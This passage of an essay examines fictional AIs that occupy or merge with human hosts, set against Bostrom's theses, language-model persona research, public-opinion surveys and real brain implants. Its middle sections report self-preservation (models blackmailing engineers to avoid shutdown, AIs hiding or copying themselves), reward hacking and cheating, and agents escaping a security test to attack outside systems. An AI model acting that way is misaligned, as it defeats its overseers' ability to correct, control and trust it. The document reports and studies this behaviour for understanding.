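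According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. The pi calculator can't keep calculating if someone switches it off or gives it a new goal, and it can work faster with more computers and energy. The same would be true of an AI that wanted to make paperclips or count grains of sand. Bostrom adds that people might threaten the AI's plans, and that their bodies are a physical resource. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to check ever more carefully that it had really made 32.

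Bostrom also quotes a warning from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently treated a woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that any mind would notice, without asking why a giant insect would find her attractive. *Upgrade* similarly treats being human as something any mind would want. It can leave STEM's wish unexplained because the audience already thinks that being human is worth having.

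### Replies to the two theses

Some philosophers think that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if they are right, many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows are impossible. Bostrom answers that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths. A superintelligence that did grasp them might be as benevolent as Dick hoped VALIS was, but its intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee that.

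The orthogonality thesis also concerns only what is possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that Bostrom supposes an AI *could* have stable, overwhelming final goals. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends the narrower claim that people who can build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. We can't infer from either claim which goals real AIs will have. Convergence doesn't cover every goal either. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that might want to use as few resources as possible.

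If high intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superintelligence could wish to be human, as STEM does. The thesis undermines the assumption that a superintelligence would naturally want this, but it doesn't explain how one might come to want it. Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting an AI's motives: its designers may have succeeded in giving it the goal they intended, it may have inherited human motives because they built it from a human mind, or it may want something because nearly every goal requires it. A fictional motive is more believable if it could have arisen in one of these ways.

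### The fictional motives, one at a time

Even an AI with a suitable motive might not need a host, because it could persuade people to help, pay them, or use robots. Before it had a body, STEM accomplished a lot by blackmailing Eron.

An AI that wanted sensation, as CasPlus does, would have to be able to feel it and to value it for its own sake. Information about the world is useful for most goals, but cameras and thermometers can supply it. Omohundro points out that a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its memory that counts its wins can change the number without playing, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button instead of eating. An AI that wanted the signals a hand sends when it touches a warm cup could likewise generate them itself. It would need a host only if it wanted the signals to come from a real hand touching a real cup. A host might well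 be the best means to that unusual goal, because a robot has no human nerves and a paid helper could only describe the feeling.

The Puppet Master wants varied offspring. A real AI would want them only for their own sake or because some danger threatened identical copies, and even then it could vary the copies without a human. Merging is an odd choice for an agent that wants its goals to survive. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that accepts a change from a malicious arsonist and ends up burning books. The Puppet Master takes a similar risk, since it can't be sure what the newborn will want. Bostrom does allow that an agent might choose to change its goals. People who decide to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake later, even if they don't especially like children now, and an AI could have a final goal about what kind of agent it becomes. An AI that wanted above all to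 be a living thing might therefore accept a merger. If it needed a human contribution, though, a copy of a volunteer's mind would work as well as the volunteer, assuming anyone knew how to make one.

Helios's motive is believable as an instrumental goal, because understanding people would be useful to almost any AI that had to deal with them. A host would help only if the AI needed to know something that people can't put into words or show in their behaviour. Otherwise it could pay people to answer its questions.

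Helios also wants to govern. For its rule to be benevolent, people's welfare would have to be one of its final goals. Bostrom warns against relying on an AI that treats people well only as a means to something else, because it may turn on them once it finds a better means. A ruler needs control of communications and force more than a body. A human face might make people readier to obey, but a willing spokesman is enough, as Gabriel is for Samaritan in *Person of Interest*. A benevolent AI would also have to weigh how a merger might affect its host.

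Concealment is easier to justify, since whatever its final goal, an AI that people want to switch off has a reason to hide. SHODAN escapes in the body of Rebecca Siddons, and Smith leaves the simulated world in Bane's. In reality, a brain or an implant would have to hold the AI or connect it to the computers that did. The person might also fall ill, get arrested or have a brain scan. Computers make better hiding places. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* links to experiments by the company suggesting that small AI models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto Android televisions and smart ovens. If a hidden AI needed physical work done, it could hire somebody online who never learned who the employer was.

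*Justice of Toren*, the warship in Leckie's novel, needs no special motive for occupying people, because its owner built it to do so. The question is then why an owner would prefer human bodies to robots or paid soldiers. The Radch has plenty of captives, and paid soldiers can refuse an order, as Awn finally did. The owner's engineers would still have to make the AI obedient, which Mianaai's engineers only partly managed to do.

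### Minds made from human writing

In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models trained on human writing, so they may have inherited a good deal from people, even though nobody copied them from a particular person's brain. That is the best argument for taking the motives in these stories seriously.

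A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. To predict what a character in a novel will do, it has to represent what that character believes and wants. Its developers then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that this further training mainly selects and refines a character the model has already learned to play. The paper, published through Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude, describes such assistants as "shockingly human-like".

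Claude models have sometimes spoken as if they had bodies. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The most likely explanation is that most of the characters in Claude's training text had bodies. An AI that took a body for granted might conceivably mind finding out that it didn't have one. That would explain STEM's wish more naturally than anything in the film does.

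Models can also pick up ideas from writing about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of an answer for Claude Opus 4, in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this, whereas paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeovers. The unfinished sentence already implied a secret goal, so the answer isn't evidence that Claude had one. But it does suggest that a model draws on such writing when it has to give an AI a motive. Marks and colleagues worry that many fictional AIs, such as HAL and the Terminator, are bad role models.

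It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour is explained by the character it plays. Perhaps the model only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. Or it may be more like a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing the character as a mask it could take off. In that case, we could learn little about what the AI wanted from a friendly or lonely character, and Bostrom's pi calculator might be a better guide than any character in these stories.

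### Do stories about bad AIs make bad AIs?

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful AIs having bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. He called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

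Transformer describes a harmless example in which a description of an AI's behavior worked like an instruction. Researchers trained a model on text saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this with misbehaviour. They compared four versions of a small language model that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary text, and another from ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed, including fictional villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

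The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios and a choice of two actions in each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from the people who check. The table gives the share of bad choices. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column, but not those in the second.

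| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models, but good examples had a much bigger effect than bad ones. Documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference in situations they didn't cover. After all four models had the same further training as assistants, the one trained on these documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained only on ordinary text. Bad examples caused lasting damage when they were added late in training. The effect of the good examples lasted better. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

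Science fiction was only part of the material. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles, stories and film plots, and the filter removed serious writing about AI as well as fiction about AI villains. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones, and they only had to choose an answer, not act on it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has an opportunity to blackmail one of them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time. Instrumental convergence could explain this, because a model that has been shut down can't pursue its goals. But in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

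In Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues say they think Claude mistook the test for the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They believe it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. An agent protecting its goals would have the same reason to misbehave under any name, so this result fits the idea that Claude was playing a part.

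The team then trained a model on stories another model had written about AIs behaving well. About 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These results show that good stories help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. Other kinds of text helped too. Training on conversations in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 3% or less. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in the original test, but it still found worrying behaviour when it tried a wider range of simulated situations.

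A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thought the whole theory was mistaken. The writer believed that fictional AIs resist being switched off because resisting is reasonable, and that real ones will resist for the same reason. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model might get the idea from a story and also work out why it would succeed.

None of these experiments tested whether an AI would want to enter a human being. If models imitate their training text, they are more likely to imitate what appears in it often, and AIs that rebel are probably much more common in fiction than AIs that enter people.

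### Training for high scores

Paul Christiano worries about an AI takeover for reasons that don't depend on science fiction. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots by rewarding the answers people prefer, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, he warned in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk that AI will take over by late 2029. He means that AIs would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no longer stop them.

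Developers train a model by setting it a task, scoring what it does, and adjusting it to act more like its high-scoring attempts. The score is supposed to measure how well the model did what people wanted, but no scoring system catches everything. If undetected cheating scores higher than honest work, training will encourage cheating. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which reproduces the lectures, summarises his conclusion that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

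Christiano's main example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents' skill at computer security in what was meant to be an isolated system. The agents got onto the internet. Fakti.bg reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and that around 700 took part in actions against Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also took over the computers running the test. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that, in Christiano's account, they were cheating to get a good mark. He thinks the incident went much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and weren't trying to take over completely.

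Christiano says that any figure for the risk is a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies developed AI as fast as they could, but he doesn't expect them to, so he thinks the chance is much lower. According to Infobae, he estimated in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control was 4% within one year and 15% within three. These estimates are a poor guide to the exact odds, but the cheating he describes has already happened.

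An AI could have both a human-like character and a desire for high scores. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast, the AI researcher Owain Evans thinks that most of the sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in language models comes from the characters they play. But he also thinks that models may cheat for rewards because of a motive that isn't fully part of the character. An assistant with both might be friendly in almost everything it did and still cheat when its score was at stake.

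Such an AI would resemble Omohundro's chess robot after it discovers that it can change its own win count. The AI needn't hate anyone or want a body. People would matter to it because they give out the scores and could stop it from cheating, so it might want to control them. But the agents in July attacked computers, which were easier to reach. In his second lecture, Christiano described the advantages he thinks AIs would have in a takeover: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. An AI could use all of these without entering a human body.

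## What the evidence says about fiction's effect on beliefs about AI

Stories about AIs with human hosts could affect what people expect of AI, even though a real AI might have little use for a host. People who blame science fiction for public fears often treat three claims as one: that people get their ideas of AI from fiction, that fiction changes how they feel about AI, and that stories of possession or merger do this in particular. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, mixed for the second, and indirect for the third.

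### Where people get their ideas

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. When asked where they had learned about AI, 45% named social media, 42% television reports, 40% films or television shows, and only 13% their own experience of products that use AI. One American said that in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly" and seemed baffled that anybody could be hopeful.

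Kelley and colleagues also cite two older polls. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a survey by Blumberg, 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but the survey grouped these sources together, so we can't tell how much of the information came from fiction.

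Far fewer people mention films unprompted. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, most often the *Terminator* films. Robots came up more than twice as often as science fiction.

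Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, got a similar result from a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. Of the 622 who said how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots and only 14 people mentioned fiction. But they may have got the idea of robots from films, which often give AI a body. People also forget where they picked up an idea, so counting the films they name probably understates fiction's influence. Asking whether they have learned about AI from films probably overstates it, since almost everyone has seen one.

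Experiments give firmer evidence that people learn from stories. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, describe studies in which people read a story and then took a quiz about the real world. They used information from the story in their answers, even when it was wrong. They did this less when the story had a fantastical setting, so readers seem to partly discount what they learn from science fiction.

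Fiction's effect may depend on how realistic people think it is. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. People who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as apocalyptic robots or possible emotional partners than to imagine them taking jobs or carrying out surveillance. Apocalyptic robot and emotional partner are roughly the roles of STEM and the Puppet Master. But people who already expect a robot apocalypse will naturally find *The Terminator* realistic, so the belief may have come before the film.

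All these surveys predate ChatGPT. More than a billion people now use AI, so the share who have learned about it from products must be far higher than the 13% found in 2019. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, a study of American attitudes to deepfakes, reports that ChatGPT was the most prominent example of AI in its three focus groups. Older impressions can persist, though. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a member of a focus group on AI in medicine recalled that they had probably first encountered AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and had thought of it as "a fantasy world".

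Newer surveys also ask about more ordinary uses and effects of AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024 about eight uses of AI. In a King's College London survey covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, people worried about what AI would do to jobs, and one in five thought it would lead to civil unrest. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development. Most of these views are hard to attribute to the *Terminator* films, which aren't about AI replacing workers.

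### Whether fiction changes attitudes

Researchers can train a language model with and without stories about evil AIs and compare the results, but they can't do the same with people, most of whom have already seen films about evil AIs. Instead, researchers either remind participants of science fiction they know or show them something new.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, two American political scientists, tested whether science fiction turns the public against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. In an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on the weapons, and which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the film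 questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Few people gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, and more raised philosophical or tactical objections.

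The researchers chose at random who got the reminder, so it probably affected the fans. But this shows only that a reminder can affect people who already know the genre well, not that the films originally gave them their views. An effect found in one group but not in the whole sample is also more likely to be due to chance, because researchers can divide a sample in many ways.

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, then a new film, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about a man who says he has built a time machine. Students who had seen the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large about two weeks later.

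Students who saw the film were hardly any more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up, and either could easily have been due to chance. Appel and colleagues argue that the film still had an indirect effect. It gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots fitted their own values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random, so the steps after the first are correlations. The researchers also suggest that understanding a robot better might put some people off.

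With fewer than 30 students per film, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so it may have missed a smaller one. The students were also about 21 on average and had little reason to think about who would care for them in old age. *Robot and Frank* is a friendly film, and one about a robot that attacks its owner might have had a clearer effect on sales.

In an earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, which Appel and colleagues summarise, people read either a short story about a robot or an ordinary leaflet about it. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human to them. So fiction can make a robot seem less eerie, at least in the short term.

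The effect of fiction may also depend on what people see or read alongside it. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that paired pictures of AI with one of two descriptions. The pictures showed either friendly robots or menacing AIs from films, such as Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* series. The descriptions presented AI either as progress or as a danger that might get out of control. Support for AI was highest when a friendly picture accompanied the hopeful description and lowest when a menacing picture accompanied the warning.

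### Why viewing and fear can go together

Watching science fiction might lead people to oppose autonomous weapons, but people who already worry about technology might also choose films about it going wrong, such as *The Terminator*. A third trait, like an interest in the future, could lead to both the viewing and the worry. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and income, but they can't measure everything that makes people want to watch these films.

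Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, asked whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted in ICDS 2018). Carpenter (2013), in *beyond robopocalypticism*, had already asked why people keep citing armed robots that rebel, when American films and television offer many kinds of armed robot, not all of which do. Carpenter suspects that people choose these examples because they were already uneasy about machines deciding whom to kill.

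Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, which let them check whether viewing came before a change of mind. How much science fiction people watched predicted neither their original support for AI nor any later change in it. This is evidence against a simple effect on everybody, but the question was about watching science fiction in general, so it couldn't distinguish fans of *Star Trek*'s kindly android Data from fans of HAL.

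Watching science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers later scored 2.89 for support on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.30 for those who didn't watch science fiction. The gap almost disappeared among people who never followed technology news. Keen viewers who often talked about technology with friends and family scored only 1.77, against 2.65 for keen viewers who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage of AI, which was mostly positive at the time, made films about friendly AI more convincing, and that conversation may have favoured films about frightening AI because they are more fun to talk about. These combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so they shouldn't carry much weight.

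The direction of the link between science fiction and people's attitudes also depends on the technology. Heavy viewers are more hostile to autonomous weapons, but in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues found that paying attention to science fiction was associated with seeing both risks and benefits in editing human genes. Fans may just have more opinions about future technology than other people do.

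Kelley and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that Hollywood has made people around the world afraid of AI. When they asked what feelings AI brought to mind, 33% of Canadians expressed worry, but only 14% of South Koreans and 9% of Indians did. These countries differ in many other ways, including which films they watch, and people on Indian survey panels tend to give answers they think will please. Still, watching films about AI can't be enough to make people worry about it.

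### Stories about implants and mergers

Cave and colleagues presented eight ideas about AI to people in Britain. One was that AI might enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human, which comes close to a merger. The table compares it with three of the others.

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
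| Become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Let us live forever through better medicine | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |

Fewer people had heard of this idea, in the media or in conversation, than of any of the other seven, and fewer thought it likely. Stories like *Ghost in the Shell* may have affected British opinion, but they haven't made their central idea familiar. Yet 38% of respondents were concerned about it, so at least a quarter of respondents were worried by an idea they didn't remember hearing before. People can evidently dislike the thought of turning into a machine without having seen it in a film. However, the question didn't mention a second mind, and a person could have a largely artificial body, as Kusanagi does, without sharing it with another mind.

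Opinions about brain implants depend on what they are for. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in November 2021, 56% thought that widespread use of brain chips to help people process information faster would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. But 77% favoured chips that would help paralysed people to move, which is the benefit Eron uses to persuade Grey to accept STEM in *Upgrade*. Most respondents had probably never seen the film, so the survey can't show how it affects its audience, but it does show that people who are wary of implants in general may still favour a medical one.

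Mind uploading is another idea closely related to merger. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans about it in February 2024 for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* Those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing the technology. On a five-point scale, people who watched it nearly every day would score about 0.9 points higher than otherwise similar people who rarely did. Frequent viewers weren't significantly more likely to think that uploading would ever happen.

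This is surprising, because many stories about uploading are grim. Brewer and Cuddy mention an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, but also one in which a man keeps uploaded minds as servants and another in which somebody repeatedly electrocutes an uploaded mind. They suggest that even a frightening story can make a technology vivid enough that people want it. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film, helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality. Some viewers of *Upgrade* might likewise remember that Grey could walk again.

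Brewer and Cuddy interviewed people only once, so their results can't establish that viewing came before attitudes toward uploading. They think it implausible that many people feel strongly enough about uploading to choose what they watch on television because of it, but an interest in futuristic ideas could lead to both the viewing and the attitudes. Someone could also welcome uploading but dread sharing a body with an AI.

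None of these studies tested a story in which an AI enters a person. Researchers could do so by giving groups of readers different versions of one story, in which a paralysed woman gets an implant and walks again. An AI in the implant would take over her body in one version, become a partner she is glad to have in another, and merge with her in a third. In a fourth, the implant would contain no AI and would go wrong, so that researchers could distinguish fear of an invading mind from fear of brain surgery. Another group would read a factual article about implants.

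The researchers would randomly assign people to these versions, then question them immediately afterwards and again some weeks later. About 400 people per version would give a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. They would also need more than one story of each kind, in case people were reacting to something particular to one story, such as a likeable heroine.

Studies of fiction's effect should ask separately how likely people think an AI takeover is and how bad they think it would be. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 Germans rate 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The risks and benefits people saw accounted for nearly all the differences in how positively they rated the statements. How likely they thought each outcome was had no significant relation to how positively they rated it.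 A story could therefore convince people that AIs will enter human minds without changing how good or bad they think that would be.

Asking readers whether an AI might want a body would also plant the idea. *From tools to thieves* (2025) avoided this kind of problem by asking Americans for their own metaphors for AI. If readers of the takeover story began comparing AI to a parasite and readers of the partnership story didn't, that would be good evidence that the stories had changed how readers thought about AI.

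Some of this research could have people do more than read. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose "science fiction science", in which researchers simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they do. Volunteers could use a helpful assistant that asks for slightly more control each time, as STEM does in *Upgrade*. The experiment could test whether people who had just watched the film refused sooner.

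### Whether the stories mislead

Cave and colleagues worry that films in which AI has a body draw attention to the wrong dangers. Someone who pictures an armed robot may overlook a program that treats job applicants unfairly. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* says that the most common accounts of AI in the English-speaking world, fictional or not, tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. Stories about hosts have both faults, because the AI is usually inside somebody's skull, and it either destroys the person or raises them to a higher form of existence. A person considering a real implant might do better to ask who can update its software and what happens if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

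These stories also encourage people to look for a motive they would recognise, such as STEM's wish to be human or Agent Smith's hatred. According to Christiano, the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 were trying to get a good mark. A viewer looking for malice in an AI could miss that motive.

Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories distract the public from what AI can already do. Stories about superintelligence might be important, but they could draw attention from more pressing problems. One interviewee observed that such dangers are easy to talk about because thinkers have described them so vividly, and that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. That is a good warning about vivid stories, but the contrast with present problems has weakened because, since the July break-out, losing control of AI is no longer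 only fictional.

On the other side, The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws its lesson from the Terminator itself. Losing control of an AI is hard to picture in the abstract, particularly if it happens through a series of reasonable decisions. *Upgrade* makes this easy to picture, because a viewer can see why Grey agrees to each of STEM's requests. The rubbish collector in *Ghost in the Shell* shows how somebody could serve an AI's purposes while believing that he was saving his marriage. Both lessons apply without an implant, since a phone assistant could ask for permission in the same way and a chatbot could tell the same sort of lie.

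The two sides are partly talking about different things. The critics' best examples concern what an AI would want and where it would be, while the defenders' concern how a person might give up control. A viewer could learn from *Upgrade* how someone might give up control without believing what it shows about the AI, much as readers seem to discount facts from fantastic stories. But viewers may not separate the two. The students in Appel and colleagues' study were sure that they understood care robots better after watching only a comedy about a burglar.

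## Plans and beliefs about merging with AI outside fiction

Several people who run AI and brain-implant companies say that humans should merge with AI, and one of them took his term for such an implant from a novelist. They usually mean a much closer connection between a person and a machine, rather than a single mind like the one in *Ghost in the Shell*.

### Musk and the neural lace

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a conference in 2016 that AI would leave people behind intellectually "by a lot". According to Nautilus, his remedy was a brain-computer interface like the "neural lace" in Iain M. Banks's novels. Musk then tweeted that a neural lace was what mattered for humanity to achieve "symbiosis with machines", as Hoffman reported in *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over*. He didn't know of any company working on one, so he co-founded Neuralink. Language Log's *The future of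 AI* (2024) calls him a long-time Banks fan. So he took the idea of the device from fiction, but that doesn't show where he got his fear of being left behind by AI.

Banks's lace is an odd choice for someone who wants people to keep up with AI. His Culture novels describe a rich, easy-going society run by AIs called Minds. Many citizens have laces, but the Minds are still far cleverer than they are, and people live well mainly because the Minds are kind. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a murdered woman wakes up on a Culture ship because another ship had given her a lace years earlier without asking or telling her.

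Musk fears that people will end up as something like the Culture's pets. In a 2018 interview, he pointed out that humans pushed other primates into small patches of jungle and zoos after becoming much cleverer than them. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that Neuralink's long-term aim is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", which would spread intelligence around instead of leaving it a monopoly. Medical implants are a step towards this symbiosis, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019).

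Musk has also argued on engineering grounds that a faster connection between people and machines would keep people involved in what AIs are doing. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a fan-site page, summarises a 2024 interview in which he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while a machine can send trillions.

That average includes the hours when people are asleep or have nothing to say. It also covers only what they send out, and they take in far more through their eyes. More importantly, a faster connection doesn't make anyone think faster. If an AI can outthink a person, the person may just receive its conclusions sooner and still be unable to check them.

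### What the implants can do

Neuralink's N1 implant sits in the skull. A robot pushes its flexible electrodes into the brain, where they pick up activity associated with movement, and software turns this activity into commands for a computer. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, received the first implant in January 2024. Some of the electrode threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, as Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* recounts, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control of the cursor.

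Musk predicted in July 2024 that a thousand people would have Neuralink's brain implant by 2026. In November 2026 the company said more than 30 people had it, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed Neuralink to begin a more advanced trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the agency has approved only the trial, not the implant itself. Only about a hundred people in the world had received an implanted interface from any company in a clinical trial by October, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

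The implant has made a difference to some participants. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) collects the company's own figures. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have matched that, and one passed 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers. In 1993 Vinge thought that a connection carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and a tenth of that has proved useful.

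A recent case involves a man in Neuralink's speech trial who can no longer talk. Engineers spent three days at his home in October 2026, and one feature they built lets him start an AI agent by imagining that he is saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that the agent, a version of Grok, then does the task on his computer. The agent takes orders from his brain, but it runs outside his head and cannot send anything back in. By contrast, STEM in *Upgrade* can move Grey's arms but claims to hear him only when he speaks aloud.

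Neuralink's product Telepathy detects what a person is trying to do. Despite the name, The Debrief points out, it doesn't let anyone read or transfer thoughts. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph has a reason to play down electrodes because it is developing a rival method, but nobody disputes that they sample very little.

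Sending signals into the brain is harder. For decades surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease with electrodes that stimulate deep parts of the brain, and deaf people with implants that stimulate the hearing nerve. In July 2026 Science Corp got European clearance to sell an eye implant that restores some vision, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*. Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eyes and stimulate the part of the brain that handles vision. Musk expects its first users to see something like "Atari graphics", according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). By November, Neuralink had not reported implanting Blindsight in anyone.

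The table compares these devices with four of the stories.

| In fiction | Nearest real device | The main difference |
|---|---|---|
| STEM carries Grey's commands past his severed spine | Implants that read movement signals and stimulate the spinal cord | They have no plans of their own |
| Gemma thinks her answers to M3GAN | Implants that decode imagined or attempted speech | They need training on the user's own brain |
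| The Puppet Master gives a man a false daughter | None; a visual implant might produce shapes | Nobody knows how to write a chosen memory |
| Old One packs part of itself into Pham's brain | None | No device stores a second mind in brain tissue |

The first row is closer to reality than the others. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Courtine and colleagues, 2023) describes a paralysed man who walked again with one set of implants over his brain and another on his spinal cord.

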